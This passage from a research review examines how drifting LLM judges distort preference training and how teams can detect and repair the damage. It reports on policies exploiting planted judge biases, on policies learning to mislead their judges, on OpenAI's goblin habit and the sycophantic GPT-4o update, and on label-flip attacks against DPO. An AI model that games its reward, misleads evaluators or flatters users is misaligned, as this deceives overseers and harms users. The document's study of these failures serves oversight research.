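The team can instead train a pair of small trial policies, which takes less compute. In Ding and colleagues' runs, for example, one pass over 20,000 pairs in batches of 32 takes 625 training steps, and they ran all their experiments on two GPUs. The team then needs prompts, and a judge that hasn't drifted, to compare the policies' responses. If the true win rate is 43.1%, as in one of Ding and colleagues' comparisons, about 410 prompts give an 80% chance of a significant result. A win rate of 48% would take about 4,900 prompts. The team should also train a second policy on the old labels with a different random seed and compare it with the first, to see how large a gap can arise by chance.

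It is less clear how well a small policy predicts what a large one will learn. Ding and colleagues trained policies of two sizes, but they did so to test whether the drift reached a policy at all, and their table of DeepSeek-V3's comparisons covers only the larger models. Two rubric edits are too few to validate trial policies. Someone would have to make many known changes to an evaluator, train small and large policies on the labels from each version, and check whether the changes that harmed the small policies also harmed the large ones.

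A team that trained with DPO and has the weights can get a first indication of drift from the policy. In the DPO loss, the margin on every pair is zero before training, so its sign afterwards shows which response training favoured. The team can hold some flipped pairs out of training and compute the policy's margin on each. If most of the margins favour the new evaluator's choices, the policy may have learned the change. But the labels that didn't flip also affect these margins. For example, a policy that learns from them to avoid rambling will favour the shorter response in a flipped pair. A trial policy trained on the old labels would provide a baseline. This check follows from the formula, and only an experiment could show how reliable it is.

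### A habit that OpenAI traced to one reward

Developers sometimes have to work backwards from a strange behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's investigation of one that arose by accident. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models behind ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often, but no evaluation score collapsed and no training metric jumped.

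In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. At the time, the company didn't find this especially alarming.

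The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality, a setting that lets users choose the assistant's style. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as all the other settings combined. A habit picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly across personalities, so OpenAI suspected the training for that personality.

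OpenAI identified the reward by using Codex, its coding agent, to search stored training outputs. Codex compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were. There must have been at least 21 datasets for the share to round to 76.2%, and with exactly 21, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time.

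The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin", because a response that contains it is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. A team that suspects its LLM judge can measure how much the word itself adds to the score in an afternoon, by replacing each "goblin" with an ordinary noun and scoring the responses again.

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without that personality. The company concludes that the habit spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. It also describes a feedback loop through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, some of which came from earlier models. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found suspect mentions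 of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first measurement in November. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex.

OpenAI doesn't say whether a language model supplied the faulty reward, so an LLM judge may not have been involved, but the method would be the same if one had been. The method depended on a word that a program could count, a setting where the problem was concentrated, and stored outputs with their scores. A drift towards shorter answers has no such word to count. A team could still break down response length or refusals by topic and setting, but ordinary changes in what users ask would also change those figures.

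### How long a policy takes to find a bias

Wang and colleagues wanted to study how a policy comes to exploit its judge, so they built a training environment, CHERRL, in which they know the judge's bias. The reward is

$$r = J + \alpha\,b$$

J is the score from an ordinary rubric-guided judge. A second judge checks for one feature and sets b to 1 if the response has it and 0 if not. The bonus α was 0.5 in the main experiments, which is large because the researchers counted a response with a J above 0.5 as a success. The policy trains on r, while the researchers also record J.

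They planted one of four preferences in each run: for specific words, a specific format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. Each preference was used in two runs, one on health questions and one on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones.

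Wang and colleagues tracked the average gap between r and J to find when the exploitation began. By the formula, this gap is α times the share of responses with the planted feature, so a gap of 0.1 means that 20% have it. They also measured how common the feature was among high-scoring responses. They defined the onset as the first step at which both measures, after smoothing, passed set thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

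In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias. The table gives the onset, an automatic detector's estimate, and the policy's score on a related test, which is IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for health. Training without a planted bias raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4.

| Task | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Detector's estimate | Test score after training |
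|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific words | 116 | 132 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Specific format | 301 | 383 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 482 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 75 | 43.2 |
| Health | Specific words | 91 | 86 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 454 | 36.1 |

The bias was present from the first step in every run, but the policy took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit it. A team that examined the policy at step 400 would have found little wrong in the two self-praise runs, which later did the most damage. Comparing the judge's verdicts with and without the bonus would have shown the bias immediately. Finding no problems in the policy is therefore weak evidence that the judge is sound, particularly early in training.

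Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in timing to how often the planted feature appears in good responses. Over the first 60 steps, they compared the odds that a successful response had the feature with the odds for an unsuccessful one. On the instruction tasks, the odds ratio was 1.09 for specific words, 0.86 for format and 0.53 for self-praise, the same order as the onsets. When a feature tends to appear in successful responses, ordinary training makes it more common, and the policy soon receives the bonus. The explanation is plausible, and the order held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus, but the evidence comes from six runs of one small model.

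The policy never learned two biases: blessings in the instruction tasks and the special format in the health answers. The researchers suggest that it produced such responses so rarely that it hardly ever received the bonus. Longer training might have changed that.

The format preference also spread slowly on the instruction tasks after its onset, apparently because it was hard to satisfy. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to write in that format, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. A small trial policy may therefore fail to exploit a bias because it can't produce what the judge rewards, while a larger model might have no such difficulty.

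CHERRL models a judge with a constant flaw, so its experiments don't cover drift, which would introduce a flaw partway through training. A policy that has already settled into a style by then may rarely produce the newly rewarded feature and so take longer to find it, or it may already produce it often.

### Searching the training log

The detector in the table is a language-model agent that looks for the onset in the training log. It can read the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from each step, but not the separate bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a habit that might explain the difference, counts how often the habit occurs, and narrows down when it began. A person could do the same with a spreadsheet, but it would be slow.

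Its best version's estimates were off from the reference onset by 20 steps on average. Most of that error comes from the format run, where the estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range of 301 to 443 that the different thresholds gave. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found the hacking in all six runs, but its estimates were off by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on the model behind it. Two simpler monitors, which examine each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A self-congratulatory phrase doesn't look suspicious in a single response, but it does when it appears everywhere after being absent 200 steps earlier.

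All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a run without it. False alarms could be a serious problem in practice, because a policy's style changes during any successful training. The agent also had to find only one planted habit at a time, which is easier than investigating a run without knowing whether anything is wrong. The planted habits were the kind that a reader recognises once someone points them out.

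### Traits that readers can't see in the labels

Goblins and self-praise appear in the rewarded responses, so someone who reads enough of them can spot the habit. But a judge can sometimes pass on a preference through responses that have nothing to do with it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a model continue lists of numbers, writing five continuations for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, told that it loved a certain animal.

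The researchers calculated how much the instruction raised the probability that the judge gave to each list, rather than having the judge write verdicts. The list with the largest increase became the preferred response, and the one with the smallest the rejected response. They trained one copy of the original model on these labels and another on the same labels reversed, then asked both about their favourite animal in 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions.

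The table shows the share of questions on which the model trained on the judge's labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the model trained on the reversed labels did. If there is no effect, this share should be about 50%.

| Judge and training method | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, fine-tuning on preferred lists | 70% | 96% | 84% |
| Probabilities, DPO | 82% | 96% | 52% |
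| Written choice, instructed judge, DPO | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Written choice, judge trained to love the animal and instructed, DPO | 2% | 84% | 62% |
| Written choice, judge trained to love the animal, DPO | 0% | 58% | 70% |

With the probability-based labels, the preference usually passed to the new model, even though the lists contained only numbers. The exception was the panda under DPO. A second round of training strengthened the effect with fine-tuning but weakened it with DPO, so the abstract's statement that traits strengthen over repeated rounds is true only for fine-tuning.

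The judges in the last three rows are closer to a normal judge, which reads two responses and picks one. Their results are erratic. The instructed judge's share of 0% for cats means that the model trained on its labels showed a weaker preference for cats than its counterpart on every question. Magistrali and colleagues describe this judge as robust against passing on its preference, but its labels seem to have moved the models in the opposite direction. Still, the 50 questions all test the same two models, so they are much weaker evidence than 50 separate training runs would be.

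The probability-based judge could also send more information per comparison. The paper describes a channel of one bit per comparison, but choosing a best and a worst list from five allows 20 combinations, or about 4.3 bits. The written-choice judge received only two lists, so its channel was one bit. Its weaker results could therefore come from having fewer options or from the switch to written answers.

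*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found a similar effect with GRPO. The policy wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and its reward was the probability that a judge that preferred a certain animal assigned to each list. The judge was the policy's starting model, with the preference added by an instruction or by training. Each run was paired with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. The pairing was necessary because training also moved the policies for many other reasons, and this movement, which paired runs shared, varied by 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the effect.

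The researchers tested 48 combinations of model, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the lists failed a validity check. The preference passed to the policy in 17 of the remaining 46, at a 5% false-discovery rate. Six of the 17 used only numbers. The researchers detected no effect in the other 29, but they could have missed small ones.

The effects were small. In the strongest case, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed between the twin runs by a factor of about 1.18 after 80 steps. Kim and Choi also sampled free answers in twelve combinations. The policy's choice of animal followed the judge in only two of them, by less than one percentage point, and with twelve tests both results could be due to chance.

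Still, there is good evidence that the judge's preference caused the transfer. In two combinations, Kim and Choi split each reward into the part the two judges shared and the part on which they differed. Training on the shared part alone moved the policy just as far from its starting point, but the transfer disappeared.

They also found what carried the preference. A judge with a given animal in its instructions favoured larger or smaller numbers, and with invented words it favoured the letters of the animal's name. The attitude the instruction expressed towards the animal mattered less than one might expect. The preference transferred in five of six combinations when the instruction was to love the animal, in three when it was to hate it, and in two when it mentioned the animal neutrally. A team that adds an example to a rubric might therefore also change judgements unrelated to that example,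 though a rubric is much longer than these one-line instructions.

Transfer largely depended on using the same model as judge and policy. With a judge from the other model family, no combination met the researchers' criterion, and neither did any of 16 combinations with larger judges, including some from the policy's own family. The larger judges still had preferences that affected their scores, but those preferences were tied to different lists. Using a judge from another family may therefore offer some protection, while having a policy judge its own work is riskier. For the same reason, a trial might not reveal this kind of transfer if its policy is built on a different model from the production policy.

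The same method also transmitted less benign traits. Kim and Choi made judges prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the policy still wrote only numbers or invented words. After 80 steps, six of twelve combinations showed an established effect, four in the direction of the judge's preference and two in the opposite direction. Seven showed an effect at some point during training, and in four of those the effect appeared in the policy's answers.

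An investigator can read the labels carefully and still miss drift. Each pair in these experiments is two lists of numbers, and a reader would see no reason to object to either choice. Tools that describe a judge's preferences might do a little better and correctly report a preference for larger numbers, but that would give no hint of an animal, let alone of rudeness.

A team can count flips, the response pairs that two judges rank in opposite orders, without understanding the labels. Kim and Choi say that the part of the reward on which their two judges differed made up a few per cent of its variance. If that share was 3% and the scores follow a normal distribution, about 11% of pairs would flip. A team with both judges could detect this in a sample of 300 pairs. It could then train a trial policy on each set of labels to look for consequences, but it couldn't tell from the pairs which consequences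 to look for.

Both studies differ from ordinary practice. Real judges mostly write verdicts under a rubric, and the one experiment close to this gave erratic results. The models were small, and the researchers chose lists of numbers because such lists carry so little meaning. A chat dataset is far more likely to reveal drift towards brevity or refusal than a hidden preference for lions.

### Repairing the policy

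If a team traces a problem to its labels, the obvious fix is to correct them and retrain. With DPO, the team still has the preference pairs. A trusted evaluator could rejudge 20,000 of them for about $31 at the price Li paid per judgment. Human labels would be better, but if the evaluator reversed 10% of the labels, a person would need 167 hours to relabel those 2,000 pairs at five minutes each.

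The team could first have people label a sample of the flips. Suppose they side with the old evaluator on 70% of them. Restoring all 2,000 old labels would correct about 1,400 labels and introduce about 600 errors. Dropping the flipped pairs would avoid those errors, but flips from a rubric edit tend to concentrate on particular kinds of question, so the policy would lose much of its guidance on those questions. Restoring the old labels and paying people to check the most affected topic is probably the better compromise.

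If nobody kept the old evaluator, a team might try to recognise harmful preference pairs directly. Shi and colleagues rank pairs by 32 safety-related features inside a reward model and discard the pairs that contribute least to safety. They report that reward models trained on the remaining pairs did better on a safety test. The method targets one known kind of harm, and it would remove an unsafe label whether drift or an annotator's mistake had caused it.

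Retraining from the original starting model is safest because it keeps nothing from the drifted policy. Continuing from the drifted policy takes less compute, and the DPO formula suggests that it can work, because it gives corrected labels the most weight where the policy is most wrong. If wrong labels have pushed the margin on some kind of question to −0.7, a correct label there has a weight of 0.67, compared with 0.5 at the start of training.

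However, the team should keep the original frozen copy in the formula. Suppose 10% of the corrected labels are still wrong, so the margin would settle near 2.2 with the original copy. If the drifted policy replaces that copy, training measures the 2.2 from the drifted position, and the margin settles near 1.5 on the original scale. Part of the drift then survives, even though the labels are just as good.

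In reinforcement learning, the natural repair is to return to a saved copy of the policy from before the onset and continue training with a corrected judge. The best detector in Wang and colleagues' experiments was up to 82 steps late, so a team should go back at least 100 steps before the detected onset. Even that copy may have begun to learn the habit, since the onset is when the habit became noticeable.

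Chen and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their survey, they write that this kind of drift "cannot be reversed by subsequently replacing the rubric", and they attribute the finding to Ding and colleagues. This is trivially true if it means only that a new rubric doesn't alter a model that has already finished training. If it means that further training under a corrected rubric wouldn't help, Ding and colleagues' experiments don't support it. They trained each policy once and compared the results. They didn't restore the original rubric after training, relabel the pairs or train a drifted policy further, and the remedies they tested all applied to the judge.

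They call the drift persistent and found that mixing benchmark pairs into the training data didn't prevent it. But the labels for those pairs also came from the edited rubric, so the mixture contained no corrected labels. Their work leaves open how much of the damage a repair would undo.

OpenAI's experience shows why replacing the faulty part may not be enough. Retiring the Nerdy personality reduced mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, as the habit had already entered its training data. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress the creatures in GPT-5.5, which hides the habit without removing it. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained the creature words, but its account doesn't include results from a model trained after those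 changes.

A third option is to change the training method so that wrong labels do less harm. Much of the work on robust versions of DPO assumes that errors are random. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, instead consider an attacker who chooses up to K labels to flip. They assume a simplified policy in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features and its log-probability depends linearly on them. For pair i, let vᵢ be the winner's features minus the loser's. Flipping the label then changes that pair's push on the policy by an amount of size

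$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert v_i \rVert$$

where the bars denote the length of the vector. This amount doesn't depend on how far training has progressed. The weights of a correct and a wrong label, such as 0.12 and 0.88 in the bread example, always add up to 1, so a flip makes the same total difference at any margin.

The score sᵢ is also the same whichever response is labeled the winner, so a team doesn't need to know which labels are wrong to rank its pairs by how much harm a flipped label could do. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores before training, and Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight.

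Yang, Xu and Lai prove a limit on how far the average push can then stray from what clean labels would give. If s₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th highest score, δ the highest score among the pairs that remain, and N the number of pairs, the explicit form of the limit is

$$\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first term covers the loss of good data, and the second covers flips that survive the trimming. Against ordinary DPO with no defence, an attacker does the most damage by flipping the K highest-scoring pairs, which moves the average push by at most the sum of their scores divided by N. That quantity already appears in the first term, so the explicit limit for Trim-K is never lower than the limit for ordinary DPO. The true error after trimming can be much smaller than the limit, and a tighter form of the theorem allows for this, but a team would need experiments to know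 whether trimming helps.

Yang, Xu and Lai ran such experiments on three preference datasets, all of which Ding and colleagues also used. They report that trimming helps most when the flips fall on high-scoring pairs, and they describe their tests with more realistic policies as preliminary. An attacker who can pick individual labels would target those pairs. A drifted rubric flips whichever labels its new wording affects, many of them on pairs of similar responses that are hard to rank. Those pairs may have low scores, in which case Trim-K would discard correct labels and keep the flipped ones.

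The method also needs an upper limit, K, on the number of flips. If a team can run both evaluators, it can count the flips, but it can also see which pairs flipped and correct them directly. Without the old evaluator, it would have to guess K, and if drift were as large as in Ding and colleagues' worst case, a safe guess would mean discarding more than a quarter of the training data.

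## What benchmark scores can reveal

Most teams run benchmarks on every new model, so a change in a score may be their first sign of drift. Few will train a second policy or search their training logs unless they already suspect a problem. Benchmarks come in two kinds. A judge benchmark compares a judge's verdicts with the labels on a set of cases, as in the usual validation check. A policy benchmark gives the trained model tasks and scores its answers.

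### Whether judge scores predict the policy

A team can use a benchmark to spot problems with a judge before training starts, but only if the score predicts how the policy will turn out. Most of the evidence comes from reward models, which do the same job as an LLM judge. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four.

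They first tested how well the score predicts performance in best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks one of several finished answers. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each test question, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. Across the reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation.

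Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine with the same origin and training prompts as the policy | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three poor ones, trained on reversed labels | 6.1, 21.9 and 42.0 | 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4 |
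| Five with a different base model or different training prompts | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The nine reward models in the first row span 19 points on the benchmark, yet the policies trained on them scored within 1.2 points of one another. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and policy performance is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the worst one. The benchmark therefore does little more than separate broken reward models from working ones. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, was also the best at choosing among finished answers, but the policy trained on it reached only 54.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reward model's base model, which came from a different line of models than the policy. Three other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

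Choosing among 16 answers limits the harm a bad preference can do, because the untrained model wrote all of them. But during training, the policy can gradually move towards answers that the reward model overrates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that benchmark pairs may differ substantially from the policy's own outputs, which are the only answers the reward model scores in training.

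In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models' benchmark scores predict how people rank the policies trained with them. They had nine reward models label responses to the same 8,000 prompts and trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO. They then put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. Scores on their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, had a correlation of 0.77 with the users' ranking. With only nine policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had compared many metrics to find the most predictive. For these top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the users' ranking.

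Benchmarks seem to predict a reward model's usefulness better when they resemble its intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on a cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%. *ToolRM* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between scores on a tool-calling benchmark and downstream results, but only when the reward models were used to choose among 32 finished answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims to correlate better with downstream results than other benchmarks do, both for answer selection and for PPO.

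All of these studies compare different reward models, whereas drift is a change in one judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, came closer to testing this by keeping the judge model fixed and changing only the form of its verdict, from true or false to a rating from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings, yet the policies trained on them did better in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties, which matters because GRPO learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt. Several of the gains were no larger than the variation between training runs, and the model that graded the policies had also helped to produce the reference labels. Still, a judge that scores lower on accuracy doesn't necessarily produce a worse policy.

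Judges with nearly equal benchmark scores can also produce very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges whose scores on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but the policy trained with one judge kept improving while the policy trained with the other collapsed. The better judge came from the same model family as the policy, so the lineage effect in Malik and colleagues' results may explain some of the difference.

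### A benchmark that doesn't cover the behaviour

A policy benchmark measures the trained model directly, so there is no need to predict how the model will behave. But it can only detect changes in the behaviour it tests, and an average score can hide even those.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the 187 such capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. When they blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94% of the refused capitals right.

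The usual totals did not show the loss, because the strict judges had changed which questions the models refused but not how many. Yue and Vance compared models trained by strict judges with models that abstained equally often but were trained on random rejections. The first group withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and the second group withheld 26.6.

Another of Yue and Vance's experiments resembles drift more closely. They copied a more lenient judge's verdicts on 750 training questions and changed only those on the twelve questions (1.6%) about former capitals, so that either all or none of the answers were accepted. Llama refused to answer 5% of unseen questions about former capitals when all were accepted and 90% when none were, while its overall abstention rate stayed between 6% and 8%. One would expect this pattern when wrong labels are concentrated on one kind of question.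 The experiments cover only short answers with a known truth, and Yue and Vance say they haven't shown whether the same thing happens in open-ended writing.

### A change smaller than the noise

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the old policy answers 70% of them correctly. The standard error of that score, the typical size of its random error, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.0 percentage points.

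Testing both policies on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, as it does for two evaluators. If F is the share of questions that exactly one policy gets right and d is the difference between their scores, the standard error of that difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{F - d^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the total score falls by 1.5 points, as agreement did in the earlier example of drift on medical questions. If F is 12%, the standard error is √((0.12 − 0.015²)/500), or 1.5 points, so the fall is no larger than a typical random error. The team would need about 4,200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

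Training also adds noise to benchmark scores. In Zhang and colleagues' results, scores from repeated runs of the same set-up had standard deviations from 0.2 to 7.1 points. With a fairly typical standard deviation of 0.6, two policies trained on identical labels would differ by more than 1.7 points about one time in twenty. Adding questions to the benchmark doesn't reduce this variation.

### A judge that scores its own effects

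Many policy benchmarks use an LLM judge to score answers. If the same judge supplied the training labels, a policy that has learned the judge's errors will get credit for them. In the bread example, a judge that has come to favour short answers would reward "Dead yeast." in training and again on the benchmark. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same problem with human approval. When the same signal is used to train and evaluate a model, failures in training and evaluation are correlated.

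A team that has kept the old judge and the old policy can separate the two changes by scoring each policy with each judge. These numbers are invented:

| | Score from old judge | Score from new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 70 | 64 |
| New policy | 63 | 74 |

A dashboard that always used the current judge would show the score rising from 70 to 74. The old judge scores the old policy seven points higher than the new one, while the new judge scores the new policy ten points higher than the old one. The rise therefore reflects a change in what the judge rewards, and people would have to decide which judge is right.

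Using a different judge for the benchmark removes the most direct form of this circularity, but policies can learn tricks that work on many judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained with judges that reason before deciding learned to write answers that mislead judges. These answers also scored well on Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, and the paper warns that even strong judges such as GPT-4.1 are vulnerable.

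### Dietz's argument about safeguards

Dietz argues in *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* that no safeguard inside the evaluator can solve this problem permanently. The essay is about search and question-answering systems, whose builders increasingly use LLM judges to rank documents or filter training data. Dietz accepts that this improves the systems and that human assessors confirm the improvement, but argues that the problem arises afterwards.

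Researchers first find that a judge agrees well enough with people when rating existing systems. Builders then put the same kind of judge inside their systems. The next systems share the judge's preferences, and the judge starts to give them higher scores for resembling it. The original check no longer applies, but the leaderboard scores still look good. To illustrate the circularity, Dietz imagines defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, an old keyword-ranking method. BM25 would then get a perfect score, though it isn't a perfect search engine.

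The usual defences are to combine several judges, vary their prompts, hide the labels or use a judge from another model family. Dietz responds that a builder can put anything from the evaluator into the system too. If a panel of three judges scores the benchmark, a builder can train against such a panel. In alignment, the policy trains on the judge from the start, by design.

The argument shows only that builders can absorb every safeguard, not that they will. It applies best to a public leaderboard, where everyone knows the evaluator and wants to win. If a team keeps a second judge out of training and out of the choice between model versions, the policy has little chance to learn that judge's particular errors. But the two judges may have shared errors from the start. Yue and Vance used four judges from four developers, and when one wrongly rejected an answer, at least two of the others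 did too in 76% to 88% of cases. Even with a majority vote of five judges, the trained models lost at least 85% of the former capitals they had known.

Dietz proposes that people judge the current systems afresh in every evaluation cycle, because a builder can't install human judgement as a reusable component. People's verdicts on new outputs don't inherit the LLM judge's errors, so they can expose a policy that has learned to exploit those errors. But once a team has trained on these verdicts, only newer ones are independent. Collecting more verdicts also won't reveal a problem if people like outputs that are bad for them.

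### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into that last problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review.

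The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment and gives no results from training runs that leave out one change at a time.

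Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, especially, according to OpenAI, on the evaluations that tested behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy.

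The expert testers who talked to the model at length noticed more. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good numbers, and it released the model. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

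The A/B test used human judgement, but it wasn't independent of the training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the metrics it uses in such tests, and the update had added the same kind of feedback to the reward. A model trained this way would be expected to do well on those metrics, though OpenAI itself says only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. The testers were more useful because they compared the model with OpenAI's Model Spec, a written standard that discourages sycophancy, and with their own sense of how the model should behave.

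Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI had already promised changes to training techniques and system prompts in a shorter post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Neither post reports whether the new evaluations would have flagged the April model.

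OpenAI doesn't say that an LLM judge produced any of the reward signals, so this may not have been judge drift. But the company had changed what it rewarded, and its existing scores did not reveal the change. Similarly, no score fell sharply when a later reward led its models to mention goblins more often.

### Benchmarks that would be more sensitive

The most direct improvement is to measure particular behaviours, such as refusals, answer length or agreement with a user's mistake, and report them by type of question. Yue and Vance's breakdown by type made the loss of former capitals obvious, but someone has to define the types. They also found a method that works without defining types, which is to rank the correct answers a model can give by how likely its judge is to reject them. After training, models refused to give answers in the top fifth 26 points more often than those in the bottom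 fifth, beyond any difference in models trained on random rejections. A team could do the same with the answers its old and new judges score most differently, though nobody has tested that.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the policy's performance slightly better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area. The difference is too small to mean much with nine policies, but a team that already has the category scores can check the lowest one without further testing.

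Adding domains that nobody used to develop the judge or train the policy helps detect drift when those domains resemble the real use, as the cultural awareness benchmark did. But a new domain doesn't guarantee detection, because the most damaging rubric that Ding and colleagues found passed both the first benchmark and a second one.

Lai and colleagues check the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. On one benchmark, the judge whose policy collapsed had given unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for the other judge. They report that this measure predicts the policy's quality better than accuracy does. However, Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. It also scored highest of the models tested, so the measure may partly reflect how closely a judge resembles Gemini-3-Pro. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*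 (2026) instead weights a reward model's mistakes by how much they would harm training. This usually improves the correlation with the policy's performance, but the correlation can still be weak.

The best evidence for using a second evaluator of different origin comes from Ding and colleagues' training runs, in which DeepSeek-V3 preferred the policies trained under the original rubric. This comparison did detect drift by examining a policy's answers, but it required a second policy trained on the old labels. Ding and colleagues also did not measure how often it would raise a false alarm after a harmless edit.
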